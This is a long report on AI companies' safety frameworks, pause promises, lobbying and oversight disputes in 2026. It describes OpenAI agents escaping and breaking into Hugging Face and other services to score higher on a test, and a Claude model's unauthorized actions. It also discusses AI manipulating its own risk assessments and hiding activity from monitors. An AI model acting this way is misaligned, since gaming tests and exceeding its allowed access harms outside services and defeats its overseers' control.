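The companies accept much of the case for public oversight. Amodei wrote in November that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and OpenAI has asked for national safety rules. Both positions concern how to govern superintelligence, but Torres asks whether anybody should build it, and no company has offered to let the public decide that.

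### Work, purpose and power

Teslo thinks that people reject a world without work because they sense that they would lose their influence over governments and employers along with their jobs. She borrows the term "gradual disempowerment" for this loss. Governments and employers have to pay attention to ordinary people partly because they need them to run the banks, power stations and water supply. If AI did all of that work, people could still receive an income, but they would have no way to insist on it.

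Even if AI obeyed its owners perfectly, the argument goes, everyone else would still lose their bargaining power. Tao Lin, the Anthropic researcher who predicted that nearly everyone would become unemployable, said that people "should be angry" at him and everyone else developing AI. He added that he lived in a bubble and would not meet those people.

Teslo herself is not sure such a world will arrive. She expects political opposition and physical bottlenecks to get in the way, and points out that AI developers' predictions about jobs may be wrong.

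Amodei has said that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to limit the disruption to jobs. He has also described a possible economy in which superintelligent systems distribute resources based on what they decide makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using rules derived from human values. That could keep people fed, but it would also leave them dependent on the judgement of the systems or whoever ran them, which is Teslo's worry.

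Torres also argues that the people who control superintelligence could use it to keep control permanently. Altman has compared the ambition to control AGI to the lure of the "ring of power" in *The Lord of the Rings*. He and Zuckerberg answer that they intend to give the technology to as many people as possible. But a subscription gives customers little power over the company, which can change or withdraw the model. Publishing the model's weights would give users more control, including those who want to do harm.

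Ball objects to the Statement because he fears that a body strong enough to prevent superintelligence everywhere would itself be a dangerous concentration of power. Anyone who wants to keep power dispersed therefore has to compare the risk from a few unaccountable companies with the risk from a powerful regulator. Which is greater probably depends on how intrusive the regulator has to be.

### The neighbours of data centres

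People who live near data centres object to their local effects. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, threatened to sue Musk's xAI, saying it was running gas turbines without the required permits at its data centre in south Memphis, near neighbourhoods that already had bad air. xAI argued that the turbines were temporary and did not need permits, and the county later permitted 15. Elsewhere, residents complain about noise, water use and the risk that their electricity bills will rise to pay for new power lines.

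Companies reply by offering jobs, tax revenue and, increasingly, money. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover its data centres' costs, to replenish more water than the centres use, and not to ask for local property tax breaks.

A company can fully address complaints about its data centres and still build superintelligence, so these complaints are easier to settle than the arguments about extinction or consent. Some people who oppose data centres do not object to superintelligence, while others see a planning dispute as their only chance to slow it down.

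### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Some critics think the companies exaggerate the danger on purpose. They argue that describing a product as powerful enough to end the world helps sell it, or that the companies want strict rules because small competitors could not afford to follow them.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the second argument in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, using an analogy to Prohibition in the United States. Baptists campaigned against alcohol because they believed it was harmful, and bootleggers profited from selling it illegally once it was banned. In Andreessen's account, sincere believers in AI risk are the Baptists, and chief executives who want a government-protected cartel are the bootleggers. He was also scornful of the sincere believers, writing that professional AI safety researchers "are paid to be doomers".

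"Doomer" has since become a common name for anyone who thinks AI might cause a catastrophe. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said in August 2025 that "doomer" narratives had been wrong. That October he accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The label covers both people who want safety tests and people who want a permanent ban, and it makes their predictions sound like a matter of temperament. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House nuclear official who signed the Statement, asked people to stop treating the debate as a struggle between "so called doomers and optimists".

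A charge about a company's motives does not settle whether its warning is true, because the company might be exaggerating a real danger. But the charge can be tested, and people inside the companies have supplied some evidence against it.

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years of work on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "This is not a marketing stunt," Coxon wrote. He said that, if anything, executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger as saying that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Hubinger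 also said that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence.

Few companies would choose to advertise this way ten weeks before selling shares. Hubinger's 10% is strong evidence that he is sincere but much weaker evidence of how likely extinction is, because it is a personal estimate and not the output of a model that others could check.

If the companies wanted strict rules to keep out competitors, they would presumably also lobby for them. Their political spending shows a mixed record of doing so.

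### Should worried researchers stay?

Coxon used part of his resignation thread to argue with his former colleagues. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build superintelligence first. He called this a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He wanted American companies to agree on a slower pace and thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

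The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon considered Anthropic's safety efforts genuine but thought no company could develop superhuman AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. More than 1,000 people in the industry, including Amodei, had signed a letter in July asking Washington to support such a slowdown.

Two weeks earlier, another researcher, Benton, had left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, but Benton thinks that was partly luck.

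In October, Bengio (2026) asked others to follow. Writing in Transformer to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", he admitted that he had once played down the risks himself because he needed to believe his life's work could do no harm. He changed his mind after ChatGPT came out. He told researchers that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He concluded that anyone who truly put safety first should leave.

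Bengio himself gave the main argument against leaving, which is that staff at frontier companies have much more information and far greater resources than outsiders. If the most worried people all left, those who remained would train the same models with fewer objections. Leaving makes more sense if a researcher's work mostly helps the company go faster, as pretraining does, or if enough people leave together to slow it down. Bengio also stands to gain from departures, since he would like some of these researchers to join LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

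Whether employees can do any good by staying depends on what happens to those who speak up, and a dispute at OpenAI made that harder to judge. On 9 October the company confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

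The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni was working with other companies to ensure that AI systems could still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

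Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher who told an outside evaluator more than a policy allowed might also have improved the investigation. OpenAI has not said what information it meant, so outsiders cannot tell whether the policy was reasonable or whether the company applies it equally to people who share less embarrassing information. The letter also warned that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement inside the company. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because colleagues also cannot tell what the policy forbids.

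### Should people stay in charge?

By November, several executives were replying that people must stay in control, which sounds much like their opponents' case. Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Altman said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future".

Mills reported that these remarks were aimed at Anthropic. People familiar with internal discussions told her that some of the company's employees think humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. A slide from several years ago that came out in litigation described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

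Their reasoning starts from self-driving cars. If statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, insisting on human drivers leads to more deaths. The same would apply to any decision that AI could demonstrably make better, and at some point refusing to let AI decide would be irrational or even unethical. Ball told Mills that this view was extraordinarily common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it.

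Amodei similarly told *The New York Times* in February that people would want to hand "life-critical" decisions to AI, but that society would need time to adapt. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Anthropic's chief executive responded angrily to the report. In a post quoted by Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will". He said AI should never govern society, but that giving it more freedom in tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug would often save lives. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that he did not address his earlier remarks.

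The distinction works well for cars and drugs but less well for his own sketch of an economy in which AI decides how to distribute resources, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. Tasks can also add up. A government that used AI to draft budgets, assess risks and advise ministers might still hold elections, but the ministers might seldom feel able to overrule the advice.

Amodei then accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" and said that they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suleyman agreed with him.

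This argument has some merit. OpenAI talks about human agency while working towards an automated AI researcher, which would take over more of its staff's decisions. But Anthropic is automating its research too. The rivals may also have chosen their language out of worry about voters. Mills found that some AI leaders were privately frustrated with talk of handing over decisions because they feared it would feed the backlash. In the same week, Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, a possible Democratic candidate for president in 2028, said that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

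### Words and money

In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and other backers launched Leading the Future, a group of political action committees with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who favour light national rules for AI over separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member running for Congress. Bores had sponsored a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

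Two former members of Congress, one from each party, set up a rival network called Public First to support candidates who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

Anthropic's donation is consistent with its public statements, but also with Sacks's accusation, since a company that hoped to profit from regulation would fund candidates who promised it. Brockman's position is harder to reconcile with his words. In November 2026 he and Altman asked for limits on how capable AI may become, but he had helped fund a campaign against a politician whose law required much less. He could answer that he wants one national rule instead of fifty state ones. But Congress has not passed a national rule, and until it does, opposing state laws leaves companies with fewer obligations.

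Bores has made the same complaint about OpenAI itself. He wrote in September that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing and then paying their lobbyists" to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Bores is not neutral, given who was spending money against him. OpenAI says that it supports mandatory national safety requirements and continues to back state laws that strengthen AI safety. It also says it is working on safeguards that no government yet requires, such as a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

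Microsoft has drawn similar criticism. Its president, Brad Smith, said in December that AI might advance too fast for people to supervise, and he asked Congress for a safety law in 2027. Common Dreams' *Top Microsoft Exec Says ‘World Capitals Will Soon Be Outrun’* (2026) pointed out that Microsoft had lobbied against some state AI regulations.

OpenAI has fought compulsory audits, which counts against the simplest version of the regulatory capture theory, that companies want strict rules in order to crush small competitors. Companies with that aim would welcome audits, because a large company can afford them more easily than a start-up. More likely, companies want rules that bind their rivals as much as themselves, and would rather wait for those than accept each stricter state law as it comes. That would be consistent with both sincere fear of the technology and ordinary commercial caution.

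The November 2026 elections are weak evidence of which side voters preferred, because the groups often campaigned on subjects other than AI. Leading the Future's early advertisements attacked Bores over his past work for Palantir, a data company whose software American immigration authorities use. Voters who turned against him after seeing one may have cared about immigration and never heard of his AI law.

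## What have the companies promised about holding back unsafe models?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish thresholds beyond which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

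The Seoul text had no exception for competition, but it let every company choose its own thresholds. The details are in the companies' safety frameworks, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by the time of the summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, and xAI released a draft that month. Companies can rewrite these frameworks whenever they like. Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework since September 2023, and its policy page still listed version 3.4, from July 2026, as current on 2 December.

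### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI made the oldest and boldest promise in its 2018 Charter. It worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but typically the project would need a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

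OpenAI is the only company that has promised to leave the race to help a competitor. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough to help, and the promise does not apply while OpenAI is ahead. The excuse that AGI is too far away is weaker than it was in 2018, since OpenAI's leaders were talking about the arrival of AGI by autumn 2026.

OpenAI may have dropped the promise. Euronews (2026) concluded that the company would no longer step aside, because the principles that Altman published in April leave out that part of the Charter. Altman also wrote that month that the answer to the lure of AGI was "for no one to have the ring", a view that fits badly with helping one project to win. But OpenAI has kept the Charter on its website, so outsiders cannot be sure which text it would follow.

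### When OpenAI would halt development

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains its rules for individual models. The rules cover only severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI rates a model's capability as "High" if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by helping someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. The company promises not to release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a novel pathogen that could kill millions. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model with a Critical capability until the company has specified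 safeguards that would be strong enough.

OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if using it is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. At that level, OpenAI requires only tighter security. A model is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it lets OpenAI produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. Under the second test, OpenAI would not have to stop if it were developing models three or four times as fast as in 2024.

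OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, so it may change the promise to halt before that promise applies.

OpenAI (2023) had described the first version of the framework as a "living document". Under that version, it would not release a model that it still rated above "medium" risk after adding safeguards, or continue developing one that it still rated "critical". The 2025 revision kept the halt but added a clause about rivals. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of danger. It must first:

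- rigorously confirm what the rival has done;
- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledge the change publicly;
- keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to prove it.

OpenAI's reason for the clause is that its safeguards achieve less once someone else offers the same capability without them. A terrorist whom ChatGPT refuses to help could use the other model. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark. It quoted a shorter version in which OpenAI said "we may adjust our requirements" without stating the conditions.

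The conditions make the clause better than that sentence suggests, but they apply to each company separately. As an invented example, suppose a careless rival raises the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack from 1% to 3%, and OpenAI would add 0.2 percentage points by relaxing its safeguards. OpenAI could reasonably say that this was not a meaningful increase. But if five companies each added that much for the same reason, they would add a full percentage point together, half as much as the careless rival did. A company can also easily stay more protective than a rival that has almost no protections.

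### How Anthropic gave up its unconditional pause

Anthropic once promised to pause training if safety required it, regardless of what its rivals did. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy matched more capable models to stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with the safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

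Anthropic had already loosened some of the details. In October 2024 it allowed six months between full rounds of safety tests instead of three, because the shorter interval had forced its teams to rush. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. That May it decided that one of its security standards did not have to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. It said the weapons risk at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, not from the few employees who could steal one. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made the change eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to.

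Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed the pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, calls it the policy's most significant update so far. Anthropic argues in the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the risk to society depends on every developer, so if one company paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

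Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it will maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what its competitors do. For AI that could automate research, it recommends much stricter standards, including security strong enough to stop the best-resourced governments from stealing a model. But it says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It will also publish safety goals for itself and grade its own progress, but it says these are "not hard commitments".

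An appendix lists the situations in which competitors' behaviour creates a duty for Anthropic. In it, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

- *Anthropic is ahead.* If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This duty ends once Anthropic believes it no longer has a significant lead.
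- *All the competitors are careful.* If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.
- *One competitor has a better safety measure.* If Anthropic could adopt the measure at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

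The list leaves out the situation that worried Anthropic enough to rewrite the policy, in which a careless competitor is level with it or ahead. The appendix requires no delay in that situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover, and it clarified in April that it remained free to do so, but the policy does not oblige it to. On 30 November it used that freedom to pause the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

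The duty to match careful competitors resembles good play in a stag hunt, where each side holds back if the others do. It can keep an industry careful, but it cannot change a careless one because it does not require any company to be careful first. If every company adopted Anthropic's text and none had contained the risk, all of them could race at full speed without breaking a promise.

Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable. He still credits the company for saying so openly, since silently breaking the old promise later would have been worse. His praise is fair, but people who joined or defended Anthropic because of the promise had no reason to think it depended on what rivals did, a condition Anthropic could have included in 2023.

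The timing also raises doubts. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said that its latest model did not cross an important AI research threshold, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in detail how it was containing the risks of misaligned models. Anthropic may have dropped the pause because pausing was about to become expensive, because it had learned that its tests could not produce the clear results that an automatic pause depends on, or for both reasons.

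### The other five companies

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, provided for pausing development or release if a model became dangerous before safeguards were ready. By February 2025, DeepMind had added that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar protections. The two other companies that had led on safety frameworks also made their promises depend on competitors. OpenAI added a clause about rivals in April 2025, and Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

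In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack if Meta could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" has a similar effect to a clause about rivals, because the promise may no longer apply once other companies offer the same capability.

Microsoft promised in February 2025 to pause both development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. Mustafa Suleyman went further in December 2025, telling Bloomberg that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that might escape its makers' control. He did not say what evidence would convince him that a system might do this.

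Amazon promised not to release a model that crosses its thresholds unless appropriate safeguards are in place. In August 2025 xAI set limits that were unusually precise but not very strict. One allows xAI to release a model that lies in up to half of the cases on a standard honesty test.

| Policy | What triggers it | What stops | Who decides | Who checks | What changes if a rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
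| OpenAI Charter (2018) | A careful rival is close to AGI | OpenAI's competing work | OpenAI | Nobody named | OpenAI helps the rival |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework (2025) | High or Critical capabilities | Release if High, development if Critical | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal safety group | A board committee, and outside testers when feasible | OpenAI may relax safeguards if the rival is careless |
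| Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Automated AI research, plus evidence about rivals | Development and release | The chief executive and a safety officer, sometimes with the board | Outside reviewers in some cases | The duty to delay ends unless all rivals are careful |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Dangerous capabilities, including automated AI research | Release, and some large-scale internal use | Internal review bodies | Mostly its own staff | The protections may depend on what others adopt |
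| Meta (2025) | Unique or significant help with catastrophic attacks | Release, or development in the worst cases | Senior managers | Mostly its own staff | A capability others offer may not count |
| Microsoft (2025) | A serious risk it cannot reduce | Development and release | Executives | Mostly its own staff | No explicit exception |
| Amazon (2025) | Weapons, hacking or automated AI research | Release | Senior managers | Mostly its own staff | No explicit exception |
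| xAI (2025) | Poor scores on set tests | Release | xAI | Mostly its own staff | No explicit exception |

### A two-month lead

Suppose a company is two months ahead of its nearest rival and is developing a model that can do nearly all AI research without help. The company cannot show that it could keep the model under control.

If the company were OpenAI, it would have to halt development, whether its lead was two months or nothing, because its framework classes a superhuman research scientist as Critical. OpenAI could relax its requirements only after confirming that a rival had such a system without comparable safeguards, which would be very hard to do if the rival was using the model internally. On paper, this is the strictest promise any company has made about such a model, though OpenAI could rewrite the framework first.

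Anthropic would have to decide whether a two-month lead was significant. A rival that was two months from having a similar model would arguably have one "soon", in which case Anthropic would not count as being ahead and would have no duty to wait. If Anthropic did consider the lead significant, it would have to delay, but the lead would shrink every week that the rival kept working. The promise would therefore give Anthropic at most two months for safety work, even if the problem took a year to solve.

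Microsoft would have to pause. DeepMind would have to satisfy an internal review before using the model for large-scale research. Amazon would have to keep the model from the public but could continue training it. Meta's 2025 framework would require nothing unless the model could also help with an attack, because automated research is not one of its triggers. xAI has not promised to stop training.

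If the rival has caught up and is careless, OpenAI still has to halt unless it can prove what the rival has built, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay. If Anthropic goes ahead by arguing that its model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose, it must get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors. It must also publish an account of the competition, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to get governments to act. These steps would make the decision more visible, and perhaps more embarrassing, but would not prevent it.

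If a rival had a more advanced model and were careful with it, Anthropic would have to match the rival's precautions, provided every other competitor with such a model was careful too. In the same situation, OpenAI's Charter would require OpenAI to stop competing with the rival and help it.

The answers are more alike if the model's only danger is that it could help an amateur make a known biological weapon. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon would withhold it until they had safeguards, and Anthropic says it will keep its protections against this danger whatever its rivals do. But all four could continue training the model. The companies' promises are firmest about customers misusing a released model and weakest about building and using one internally, where recursive self-improvement would begin.

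### Who decides that a model is too dangerous?

In nearly every framework, the company that built the model also judges whether it has crossed a threshold. In 2026 that judgement proved difficult even for Anthropic, which publishes more about it than most companies do.

Anthropic considers AI research automated if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. To meet the second test, progress must be twice as fast as before, measured over at least three generations of models, and AI must plausibly be responsible for much of the increase. For example, if extra computing power and better methods had previously made training 9 times more effective in a year, doubling the rate would mean two years of progress in one, making training $9 \times 9 = 81$ times more effective.

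Anthropic clarified this definition in April and changed it again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be much slower without AI. Anthropic said it wanted to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which it had found hard to define.

In August, Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by a factor of less than 2. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned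 towards thinking it had not.

On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. On 9 November, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. This is compatible with the prospectus, which describes where the company's research is heading rather than a single model.

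Acting on a forecast is sensible because the research behind faster progress has already happened by the time that progress shows up in test results. But forecasts are harder than test results for outsiders to check. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence might help other developers go faster. If so, competition adds to the danger and also limits what the public can learn about it.

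Anthropic also has considerable control over when outside reviews happen. It must commission one only if it concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and the public version of its report leaves out important information. However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one at any time. A separate annual review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures but does not assess whether its decisions were safe.

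Anthropic says it is still working out what meeting the threshold implies. Its policy might soon cover more than individual models, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to add a framework on how fast AI development should go.

Some of the companies' promises have legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI and Anthropic both address such laws in separate documents, so their best-known promises are probably not the ones a court could enforce. OpenAI (2026) introduced its legal document in May and said that its Preparedness Framework went beyond what the law required. The legal document covers OpenAI's released models, but it covers internal models only in some cases, where the danger is that they might evade human oversight.

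### What could "assured safe" mean?

Companies promise to hold a model back until it is safe enough, which assumes that somebody could show that it was. For today's models, a developer can combine several arguments. OpenAI lists five for the danger that a model causes harm by itself:

- the model cannot carry out the harmful task without help;
- it reliably applies human values;
- it reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm;
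- people and other AI systems would catch it;
- it has no access to the tools or networks it would need.

Most of these arguments get weaker as models become more capable. A superintelligence could, by definition, carry out nearly any intellectual task without help. People would struggle to catch it, because it would be better than they are at hiding what it was doing. Cutting it off from every tool and network might still work, but a company that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it would want to use it. The remaining arguments, about values and instructions, amount to a claim that the developer has solved alignment, which no company says it has done for superintelligence.

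Anthropic warns that once AI has automated much of the research, it might also do much of the assessment of its own risks, and might be able to manipulate the results. Anthropic already asks Claude to review its risk assessment, though staff write the report and executives approve it.

Nobody can assure safety in the sense of reducing the risk to zero, so companies argue about likelihoods. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that it is "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that affects nearly everything they do and that nobody has noticed. If they did, the report considers a catastrophe "somewhat likely to be mitigated". To put invented numbers on those phrases, suppose the chance of hidden misalignment is 2% and the safeguards would fail 40% of the time. The risk of catastrophe is then up to

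$$0.02 \times 0.4 = 0.8\%,$$

or one in 125. If a company built six such models and the risks were independent, the total would be $1 - 0.992^6$, or about 4.7%. A developer could honestly describe every one of those models as very unlikely to cause a catastrophe and still impose a risk that few people would knowingly accept.

"Safe" can also mean that a model's benefits justify its risks, a judgment Anthropic must explain in each of its reports, or that the model is no more dangerous than those rivals already offer. Both are easier to show than a low risk of catastrophe, and a company under pressure could shift from one meaning to another while still calling its models safe. A useful promise would state the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe and name someone outside the company to judge whether the evidence showed that a model was within that limit.

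Amodei wrote in November that he believed it was possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That sounds broader than anything in Anthropic's policy, because it makes no exception for when a rival is level or ahead. But it depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and he did not say what evidence would change their minds.

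## When have companies held models back, and what did their rivals do?

OpenAI first withheld a model over safety in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of plausible English. It published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had trained and published their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing time. The nine-month delay did the company little harm because it had no product to sell.

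Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but kept it for safety research and testing, partly because it did not want to speed up a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and the race started anyway. Google announced its own chatbot within ten weeks, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous. *The New York Times* reported that year that some OpenAI executives had wanted to release a chatbot quickly because they feared another company would do so first. Anthropic's decision to wait could not ease that fear, because OpenAI could not know how long Anthropic would wait.

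### Claude Mythos goes to selected partners

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The news pushed the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for new models. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners. Such a limited release lets defenders fix flaws before attackers get a similar tool.

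The restriction cost Anthropic whatever it could have earned by selling its best model to everyone, a sum outsiders cannot estimate. Seven months later, Anthropic released a successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists among the company's publicly available models.

On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have a Critical capability for cyberattacks, the highest level in its safety framework. Defenders therefore had at most four months before a second company had a comparable model, and longer before the public could use one.

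*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, like Anthropic, now takes the precaution of releasing models to selected partners before releasing them more widely. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or it may have reached the same conclusion once its own models became good at hacking.

### OpenAI pauses after its agents attack other companies

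OpenAI revealed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July. Its agents had escaped to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test, and they also broke into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

OpenAI described its response on 18 August in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It gave two reasons for slowing down, the attack and the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. The company held back several kinds of work for different lengths of time:

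- Straight after the attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed each project separately.
- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for succeeding, which can teach it to cheat if cheating also earns the reward.
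- It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold without giving an end date, while smaller training runs continued.

Other research and work on customer products also continued, so the pause was partial, but it affected training, where the accident had happened. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, notes that the escaped model had not been released, so a promise to delay its release would not have protected Hugging Face.

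OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It published a figure only for the automated monitoring of its models, which now uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models do. Unlike a two-week pause, the monitoring will keep slowing research for as long as it uses that computing power. OpenAI expects staff to stop a model's activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of an alarm.

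OpenAI had promised to halt development if it rated a model Critical. It said only that Astra *might* be Critical, and it paused just the work that didn't meet the new security rules. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September customers were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. That date was at most five weeks after OpenAI first judged that the model might be Critical.

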